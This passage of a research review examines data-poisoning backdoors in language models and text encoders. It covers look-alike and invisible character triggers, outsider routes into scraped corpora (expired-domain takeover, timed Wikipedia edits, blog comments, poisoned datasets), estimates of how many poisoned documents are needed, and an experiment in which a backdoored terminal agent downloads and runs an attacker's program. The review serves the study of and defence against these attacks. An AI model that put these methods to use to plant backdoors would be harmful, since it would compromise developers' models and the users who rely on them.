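The researchers set the weight $\beta$, which determines how much the backdoor counts compared with normal behaviour, to 0.1. In most of the experiments, each training step used 128 clean prompts and 32 poisoned ones per backdoor. Installing a single backdoor took less than two minutes on one graphics processor.

The altered encoder worked almost normally on clean prompts, even with 32 backdoors, each with a different trigger character. But some prompts needed more than one replaced letter before the original subject disappeared, and backdoors meant to add an attribute sometimes failed on pictures of celebrities.

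The attacker downloads a trained encoder, retrains it and tricks people into using the altered version, for example through a web address that resembles the real one. This attack does not involve a scraped corpus. The attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into users' prompts, and Struppek and colleagues suggest a malicious tool that offers to improve those prompts. The attacker chooses the loss, the weight $\beta$ and the share of poison in each step, whereas a person who posts text on the web controls none of these. The experiment is good evidence that an encoder can hold such a backdoor, but it provides little evidence of how likely poisoned web pages are to create one.

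### Why the results may not carry over to current language models

BERT's classifier and the *BadNL* models relied on the "unknown" token, and the edit in Li and colleagues' translation experiment was also meant to produce it. Most current tokenizers fall back on bytes instead, which changes the attack in two ways.

When a tokenizer replaces look-alikes with an "unknown" token, different look-alikes can all produce the same signal. Li and colleagues could therefore pick their replacements for the translation system at random, since each poisoned sentence reinforced the same association. A byte-level tokenizer gives every look-alike its own tokens, so an attacker would have to use the same replacement each time or hope that the model learns a more general pattern, such as a foreign letter inside an English word. Either might work, but we can't tell from results on BERT.

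On the other hand, byte-level tokenization makes a trigger more precise. If the trigger is an "unknown" token, an innocent user might set off the backdoor by typing an unusual symbol. In the image experiment, CLIP's tokenizer used byte-pair encoding, like GPT-2's, and the separate tokens let the encoder distinguish 32 trigger characters.

Recent work on larger models supports parts of the idea. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) put backdoors into three multilingual models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They poisoned 3.3% of the examples in a toxicity dataset and used a rare string as the trigger, once in Latin letters and once in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The success rates of the two versions differed by less than 1%, so the script seems to matter little. The model mattered far more, as the Latin trigger worked 51% of the time in Aya, 69% in Llama 3.1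 and 99.4% in Gemma when both the poison and the test sentences were in English. But neither trigger was a look-alike, and the researchers flipped the labels themselves.

*Invisible Safety Threat* (2026) describes a language model that an attacker has fine-tuned to read and answer hidden messages written in invisible characters. So the tokenizer doesn't necessarily prevent a model from reading these characters, at least when the attacker controls the fine-tuning.

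Other recent papers sound closer to the question than they are:

- The "invisible tokens" that Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* are not Unicode characters. The attacker adds special tokens to the tokenizer, and a program inserts them out of the user's sight. This requires control of both post-training and the software that handles the input.
- *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) mentions look-alikes as possible triggers for an attack on reasoning models. The harm comes from an embedding that the attacker has optimised and implanted, and the trigger only calls it up.
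- *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) proposes look-alike triggers, but again for an image generator whose text encoder the attacker has altered.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of Li and colleagues' look-alike attack on a current language model. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) still uses their 2021 paper as its example of the method. The overview of backdoors in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) covers words, phrases, writing styles and sentence structures as triggers, but not look-alikes.

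The missing experiment is to pretrain a model with a byte-level tokenizer on web text that contains a known number of look-alike poison documents, put it through normal post-training, and compare the look-alike trigger with a plain string. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest result. In the agent trained for that paper, a trigger of rare Unicode punctuation worked on 10.5% of test prompts, against 92.7% for an ordinary string. This is only a hint that look-alike triggers would work poorly, because the punctuation was not a look-alike and the two triggers reached the agent in different ways.

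A current model could probably learn a look-alike trigger. Wei and colleagues' small models learned altered spellings in pretraining, and CLIP learned to respond to a single foreign letter. It is unknown whether the backdoor would survive post-training or how many documents it would take.

### Whether people notice

Readers can't spot a look-alike by eye when the font draws both characters identically, as Arial does for the pairs that Wei and colleagues chose. But many characters in the Unicode Consortium's list are only similar, and researchers often use terms like "indistinguishable" loosely. In Li and colleagues' translation example, the three replacements are mathematical letters in bold italic, Gothic and typewriter styles, which would look strange at the start of a news sentence.

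The same happens in work on detecting backdoors in image generators. *BlackMirror* (2026) gives the word "photo" with a circumflex on the first "o" as an example of a change that readers cannot see. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) recreates the *Rickrolling* attack with six trigger characters, two of which are ordinary letters with visible accents. A high success rate with a visible trigger is not evidence that a hidden one works equally well.

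Li and colleagues report no test of whether people can spot their look-alike characters. *BadNL* does report a human study, in which ten paid workers compared 700 pairs of clean and triggered texts, 100 for each type of trigger, and rated how similar the meanings were. Invisible characters scored best, as expected, since both texts look the same on screen. The study did not ask the workers to look for signs of tampering in a text without the original next to it.

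The best direct evidence on whether people notice look-alike characters comes from web addresses. Tran, Sawaya and colleagues (2019), in *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, surveyed 2,067 people and found that their ability to recognise look-alike domain names varied with visual similarity. This supports treating identical and merely similar characters separately. It doesn't give a detection rate for corpus reviewers, who read whole paragraphs for content and may have no reason to examine single letters.

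*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes the stealth of the *Rickrolling* triggers, arguing that a system can easily detect and handle single non-Latin characters even if users overlook them. Struppek and colleagues, who designed these triggers, suggest scanning prompts for such characters, but point out that this would miss other triggers, such as acronyms.

The disguise may matter more when someone triggers the backdoor than during training. A person who wants a translation may paste in a sentence that the attacker wrote, and would probably hesitate if it contained a string of nonsense. If the trigger uses characters that look identical to the normal letters, the sentence looks normal. In the comment-filter attack, the attacker types the trigger and doesn't need to hide it from the reader, but the look-alikes keep the insult readable to its target.

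## Tracing how an outsider's text gets into a scraped corpus

Researchers built nearly all the backdoors described so far by putting the poison into the training set themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that a vast literature likewise assumes the attacker can do this, and ask whether an outsider could get anything into a real dataset. The answer depends on what the outsider controls. A website's owner controls whole pages and a commenter on a stranger's blog controls a few dozen words, but neither decides what ends up in the corpus.

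### Publishing a page and waiting for a crawler

The simplest route is to put the text on one's own website. The owner chooses the text and can change it at any time, but can't control whether a crawler visits or whether the page passes filters like Olmo's, which removed about 85% of crawled documents.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks site owners to pass poisoned material to AI crawlers so that it enters training corpora through many sites. The Register reported that the material was computer code with subtle errors.

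The campaign's effect on any model is unknown. Counting the participating sites or the crawlers that visit them would not measure it, because most of what a crawler collects never reaches training. The code has no trigger, so Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor doesn't apply to it. Faulty code can only make a model somewhat worse at programming in general, and the working code in the corpus counteracts it. Models already train on plenty of code that contains accidental mistakes.

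### Taking over addresses that a dataset lists

Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, not the pages or images themselves. This is common for captioned images, which take up too much space to pass around and can raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a program that visits each address and downloads whatever is there that day. Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this arrangement split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and the people who use it later can see different things at the same address.

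The list is vulnerable because people lease domain names, and when a holder stops paying, anyone can take the name over. The new holder then controls what every future user of the list downloads from that domain. The captions don't change, because they are part of the list.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then worked out how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains that offered the most images for the money:

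| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
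| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M the day it was released and found that an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year and some of the domains collected first had since expired.

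The paper's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for one year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. The researchers calculated the figure from domain prices in July 2023.

The researchers bought six domains for each dataset to see whether anyone still used the lists. Their server answered every image request with "not found" and logged it. It received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. To identify people downloading a dataset, the researchers counted an internet address only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset and at least half of its requests to their domains were for those images. In six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

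To test what the poison would have done, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. An attacker using this method can't write captions, so they chose images whose captions already contained the words they needed. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model put a particular picture into the wrong class 60% of the time. In another test with 1,000 images, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

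The researchers did control the addresses, and the downloads were real, but they simulated the poisoning on their own machines. The evidence is still unusually complete, because the simulated attacker had only the abilities that $1,000 would buy.

Before publishing, the researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets now come with a hash of each image, which the most popular download program can check to detect any change. But three large collections released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no such hashes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on backdoors, still says that securing web-scale datasets "will need to become a priority".

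Most text corpora are less exposed to this attack. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a corpus built from its 2024 releases contains what the crawler downloaded in 2024, even if someone else owns the domain now. Someone who buys an expired domain can influence only later crawls, as any site owner can, but the domain may already have a clean record and links pointing to it. A text dataset that consists of links has the same weakness as the image lists.

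### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will rarely affect a training set. However, Wikipedia forbids crawling and instead regularly publishes a complete copy of its articles, which developers train on. If a bad edit is online when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit so that it is copied before it is removed.

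The attack works only if the outsider can predict when a given article will be copied. Copying the English Wikipedia took nearly a day, and the program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. From earlier copies and the public record of edits, the researchers could predict when it would reach an article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. Wikipedia does not publish the true times, so the researchers inferred them from which edits each copy contained, which left them uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average.

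They also needed to know how long bad edits last. They considered it unethical to make any, so they searched 18 months of Wikipedia's history for the kind of comments volunteers leave when they undo an edit. About 32% of the undone edits had lasted more than an hour.

An edit can fail by coming too late, after the program has copied the article, or too early, so that a volunteer removes it first. If $D$ is the set of articles and $a$ is how far the attacker shifts each edit from the predicted time, the share of edits that end up in the copy is at least

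$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D} b_i(a)\,\big(1-r_i(a)\big)$$

where $b_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit to article $i$ comes before the earliest time at which the program could have copied it, and 0 otherwise, and $r_i(a)$ is the probability that a volunteer has removed the edit by the latest such time. The best value of $a$ gave 0.065, or 6.5%.

This is so much lower than 32% because the estimate assumes the least favourable copying time for each edit. Suppose the program copied an article at some point between 14:00 and 14:50. The formula counts an edit at 14:10 as a failure, although it may well have been in time. It counts an edit at 13:50 as a success only if the edit would have survived until 14:50.

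In other respects, the researchers say, the 6.5% estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast one person may edit and its bans on vandals. Even at 6.5%, getting bad text into 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits within a day or so, and someone would very likely notice.

Smaller Wikipedias may be easier targets. The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and estimated that 22 were more vulnerable than English, largely because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and the timing is more predictable. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

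The Wikipedia route matters less for English models than it used to. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in BERT's training set, but it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding a copy back until volunteers had checked it, but did not report that Wikipedia adopted either.

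### Commenting on other people's pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a route that reaches many ordinary websites, not just Wikipedia, and settled on public comments. The outsider controls only the comment. The site's owner decides whether it appears, and whether it then reaches the corpus depends largely on the rest of the page.

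The researchers split the journey into steps and estimated the share of pages that passes each one. They took a sample of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, which were question-and-answer pairs with an average length of 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools used for Dolma 3:

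| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page counts as English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the whole estimate is

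$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measurements support the lower figure.) Someone who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages picked at random. Most of those attempts would end immediately, because the page has no comments. Only about 6,300 comments would have to appear online, which is a small number for an automated spammer.

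The filters did not detect the poison, since the pass rate for poisoned pages did not differ significantly from the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using earlier results, but this did not significantly improve survival. Both results make sense if the filters evaluate whole pages, because a short comment hardly changes a long page. Developers therefore can't count the 94.5% loss as a defence against poisoning. Much of it comes from the language filter, which removes non-English pages because Dolma 3 is an English corpus, and a multilingual corpus would keep many of them.

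The figure of 190,000 attempts is uncertain because the researchers posted nothing on live websites. They installed WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, on their own machines, set it to allow anonymous comments, and confirmed that an automated post ended up in the extracted text. Real sites often have spam filters, moderators or a login. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If the same share applies to the 3.4%, the chance for a random page falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempts rises to about 820,000, while the number of comments that have to appear online stays at 6,300.

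The calculation also leaves out timing. It starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected and in effect assumes that the crawler returns after the comment appears and before a moderator deletes it. For an old blog post, that could take a long time or never happen.

The target of 250 comes from a different kind of attack. Souly and colleagues used long documents that paired a trigger with gibberish, whereas Graf and colleagues' comments promote one company over another in a few sentences. In Graf and colleagues' training runs, such comments did shift small models' preferences, though the shift was much smaller after post-training. The 190,000 figure therefore reflects how much text is lost on the way into the corpus and shouldn't be read as the number needed to plant a backdoor.

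Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% result with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more documents. That would be true only if somebody tried to comment on every page in the crawl, because 0.13% is the chance of success for one page. An attacker who tries 190,000 pages out of billions affects a tiny part of the corpus.

All of this applies to one pipeline, and other developers use other crawlers and filters. Some also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting with GPT-4o-mini on about 300 pages for each type of poison. Claims that one company was better than another survived on 65.3% of the pages, a trigger string on 6.7%, and answers made of random Unicode characters on 1.2%. The researchers did not test look-alike characters inside words, but those would probably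 disappear too, because a model that paraphrases a sentence tends to spell the words normally.

Buying advertisements did not prove a workable way to get text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to have text shown on thousands of sites whose owners never see it beforehand. Common Crawl saves a page without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, the researchers found no text advertisements, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

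They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them loaded their content in a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but no advertiser wrote any of it. Two thirds of it was topic links that Google shows when it has no ad for the slot, and the rest was stray program code.

### Uploading a poisoned dataset

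Developers also download ready-made datasets that other people have put online, especially for post-training. An outsider who publishes one controls complete examples, including the answers that the model should learn. Li and colleagues gave themselves the same control in their experiment with toxic comments. A poisoned dataset only has to look useful enough for someone to download, because it doesn't have to get past a crawler or a text extractor.

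Microsoft's security researchers treat this as a practical threat to coding agents, which are models that write and run programs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. Because an agent acts on its output, a few bad examples could do much more damage than they would in a chatbot, which can at worst give a bad answer.

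A poisoned dataset is a different problem from a poisoned web page. A developer who downloads a dataset chooses it by name and can look into who made it, which is impossible for each of the billions of pages in a crawl. But each example has more influence on the model in post-training than in pretraining.

A prompt injection can also poison training data, because developers train some agents on recordings of other agents using the web. Instructions planted on a page could make the recorded agent do something harmful, and a model trained on the recording would then learn the same behaviour. The outsider needs to control only one page that the first agent visits.

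### Poisoned training or poisoned search results

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false page can change an answer without having been in any training data. People regularly confuse this with training data poisoning.

*Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website about which technology reporters are best at eating hot dogs. He made up a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search repeated his claims, but Anthropic's Claude did not present them as fact.

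Live search explains this much better than poisoned training data, which is Schneier's account, because collecting and filtering data and training a model take far longer than a day. The chatbots' answers also changed after the journalist edited the article, which would not happen if the models had only learned the claim in training. At first the chatbots sometimes added that the article might be a joke, and after the journalist wrote that it was not satire, they seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

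The hot-dog article got past a search engine that had very few other pages on the subject. It did not have to survive extraction, deduplication or a quality filter, so its appearance in search results is not evidence that it could have entered a training corpus. A false claim in search results is also easier to correct, because the results can change as soon as the page disappears or other pages contradict it. When a reader asked the chatbot Grok about the hot-dog ranking on the day of Schneier's post, Grok already described the article as deliberately fake. A claim learned in training stays in the model until someone trains the model again.

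The dispute over the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages, involves the same confusion. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots often repeated the network's false stories. The network's critics suspect that its articles are meant more for AI systems than for human readers. Other researchers, who asked different questions, rarely got such answers. They suggested that chatbots use these sites mainly when a search on an obscure topic finds little else.

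Both sides mostly looked at chatbots' answers, and an answer that cites a Pravda page shows that the chatbot found the page in a search. To show that the network had changed a model, one would have to turn off search and ask again, preferably comparing models trained before and after the network began publishing. Finding the network's pages in a training corpus would be evidence that they got in, but not that they had any effect. A page that a chatbot finds in a search today may still end up in next year's training data.

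### Looking for real cases

Carlini and colleagues are among the few who have searched existing datasets for an attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset came out and now served different images. In CC-3M, where they had the original images, they checked every domain with more than ten images. The one domain that fitted the pattern returned an advertisement for every image and belonged to a company that trades in unused domains.

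The researchers found no domain in LAION-400M that met their criteria. But by August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images differed from the originals, according to a CLIP-based comparison. The researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and nothing they saw looked malicious. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried an attack. Site owners resize, replace and delete images all the time, so an attacker could hide malicious changes among many harmless ones.

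These searches for replaced images covered two datasets and ended in 2022, so they can't show whether anyone has planted text. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues report a confirmed case of look-alike or invisible characters used as poison in a web-scale corpus, and neither team needed such characters for its own attack. Replaced images work because nobody compares them with the originals, and a comment about cars can pass as an ordinary opinion.

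Disguising an edit would help an attacker most on Wikipedia, where volunteers check changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that their proposed defences would struggle against changes that affect only machines and look valid to a human reviewer, such as a letter swapped for a look-alike. If no volunteer noticed the swap, it could stay in the article for months and enter every copy made in that time, so the attacker would not need to predict when a copy would be made. But the attacker would have to repeat the same edit across many articles to have any effect on a model, and one volunteer with a text search could find them all.

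## Estimating how many poisoned documents a model would need

Whether these routes are a practical threat depends on how much poison has to get into the corpus. Getting 250 pages in through blog comments might take about 190,000 attempts, and getting a million in would take hundreds of millions. Recent experiments suggest that the amount needed for a simple backdoor does not grow with the corpus, contrary to what researchers long assumed. Their results conflict on more complicated behaviour and on what remains after post-training.

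### Poison as a share of the training data

Older work usually gives the amount of poison as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues did the same in the first experiment to poison pretraining data and then test the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. For each of four attacks, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They then post-trained the models on clean example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

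The poison imitated chats in the formats of five existing chatbots. None of these matched the format used in post-training, because a real attacker would not know it.

Three of the four attacks still worked in the finished chatbots. With the trigger present, the gibberish backdoor spoiled up to 100% of answers. In models with more than a billion parameters, the backdoor for stealing prompts revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten attack did in clean models. The planted preferences also remained. The backdoor for getting harmful answers failed. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

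The gibberish attack worked about as well with 0.01% of tokens poisoned as with 0.1%. At 0.001%, or one million tokens, the backdoor still survived post-training.

These results can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens matters, because every model trained on the same total number of tokens, so one million poisoned tokens was always 0.001%. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, with 5.9 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 59 million poisoned tokens if the share matters, but still only one million if the number does.

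Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison even 0.1% of the pretraining data. They multiplied Wikipedia's share of the OLMo pretraining data at the time, 4.3%, by Carlini and colleagues' estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned, and got 0.27% of the corpus. This argument no longer works for Dolma 3, where Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents, so someone who replaced every article would still control less than 0.1% of the documents.

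### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much and twice as much text, to separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size.

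For each of the resulting eight combinations, the researchers trained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

The researchers chose the gibberish backdoor because its effect can be measured right after pretraining. A backdoor for harmful answers can only be measured after safety training, because until then the model will continue a harmful text even without the trigger.

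To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. The text was noticeably worse once the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, their threshold for success.

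The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The researchers suggest that this offsets the dilution.

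They tried no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this backdoor could be well below 250.

The pattern also held for the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. The researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point, with between 0.1% and 5% of examples poisoned. The backdoor had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, regardless of the poison rate.

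Post-training gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three the German backdoor passed an 80% success rate with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a curve to these results,

$$\text{ASR}=\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. Solving for $\beta$ gives

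$$\beta=\frac{\ln\ln(n/2)-\ln\ln(1/\text{ASR})}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The dataset size has little effect because it is inside two logarithms in the formula. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples required. The formula is a rough fit and underestimates how many poisoned examples the experiments needed for 80% success, so only the trend is informative.

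### Why more clean text may not help

A good trigger is rare, so adding clean documents gives the model few or no examples of a normal response to it. The model still learns what follows the trigger mainly from the poisoned documents, which would explain why their number matters more than their share of the training data.

General damage to a model should depend more on the share, because poison and clean text then affect the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage. They compared poisoned models with clean ones on ordinary text and found that the relative rise in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly follows a power law,

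$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate by tokens. In a simple theory $a$ equals 2, so halving the poison rate cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and the length of training. The researchers did not test any triggers, so their result doesn't contradict the finding of a near-constant number. The two concern different kinds of harm.

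### Limits of the 250-document result

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the 250-document backdoor survives realistic post-training. They also say more complex behaviour may need more poison. Their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's, so applying the result to current models means extrapolating a long way.

The researchers' tests after poisoning suggest that a backdoor can fade with further training. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. The researchers then trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 were enough to bring it below 30%. This test favours the defender because the examples train directly against the unwanted behaviour, which a developer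 who doesn't know about the backdoor couldn't target so precisely.

Even within the same paper, the number varies with the behaviour and the way the poison is distributed. In one experiment, Pythia learned the German backdoor after about four batches of entirely poisoned examples. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so Pythia needed about 4,000. Concentrating poison like this is inefficient because the model makes only a few adjustments based on it. The result did not depend on whether Pythia had finished a quarter of its pretraining or nearly all of it.

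### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that does something more dangerous than produce gibberish. They targeted a command-line agent, a model that carries out requests by typing commands into a computer's terminal. When the backdoored agent encounters the trigger, it issues a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

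The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with example answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

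One trigger was a type of ordinary file path, which a user might mention in a request without any action by the attacker. The other was a rare Unicode string, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts with the trigger and let it answer each prompt 32 times. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contains the malicious command. These are the averages of three runs after all post-training:

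| Parameters | File path, 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers allow 32 tries because an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger needs only one success. The success rate on a single try matters more to an individual user, and for the rare string it is below 2% even in the largest model.

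The successes were also uneven. If every answer to a rare-string prompt had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries would be

$$1-(1-0.018)^{32}\approx 44\%$$

The actual share was 10.5%, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on some prompts and in some runs, and never on most others.

Some of the gap between the triggers may come from the task and not the trigger, because the prompts differed. Those with the file path asked for help with setting something up, where downloading and running a program is a plausible step. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The placement of the rare string does not explain the gap, because inserting it directly into the user's request raised the success rate only to 12.5%.

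Clean models never issued the malicious command, with or without a trigger, so the poison caused the behaviour. Post-training did not remove the behaviour. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate with the file path was 92.0% after training on example answers and 92.7% at the end of post-training.

The style of the poison made a large difference. Hu and colleagues first copied the approach of Zhang and colleagues, using made-up chats in which the agent responds to the trigger with the command. They then tried ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that states the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. After post-training, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent with the file path succeeded 3.2% of the time with the chats and 92.7% with the prose. They suspect that post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but leaves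 a false belief in place because no clean example corrects it.

### Fewer documents in the agent experiment

At the full poison rate, the prose attack used about 500,000 documents. The researchers also trained 4-billion-parameter models with fewer poisoned documents, using the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of tokens, the final success rate was 1.4% in 32 tries and 0.07% in a single try. That result comes from one run, and chance probably plays a large part in it, because the 32-try rate was lower, 0.8%, with 50,000 documents.

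In another single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, higher than any of the three runs of that model size with ten times as much poison. So the experiment shows that 2,500 documents can have some effect, because the model trained on them never issued the command without the trigger. But it can't show how the success rate depends on the number of documents.

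With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. The documents were much shorter than those used by Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens instead of 1,680, which may partly explain why the results seem to contradict each other. The 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The 2,500-document run, with about 500,000 tokens, is a closer match, and the command backdoor barely worked there. Evidently, a backdoor that runs a specific command after three stages of post-training is harder to plant than one that produces gibberish in a model with no post-training.

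### Planted preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They worked out how comments reach a corpus, then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to test the comments' effect. The poison had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival in three pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna).

They measured the effect by comparing probabilities. For each of 20 new questions per pair, they took two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and checked which one the model considered more likely. A model without a preference would favour the attacker's company about half the time. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, in the form of short chats, that share rose by the following amounts compared with a clean model:

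| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 150 million | +20.1 points | +5.6 points |
| 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points |
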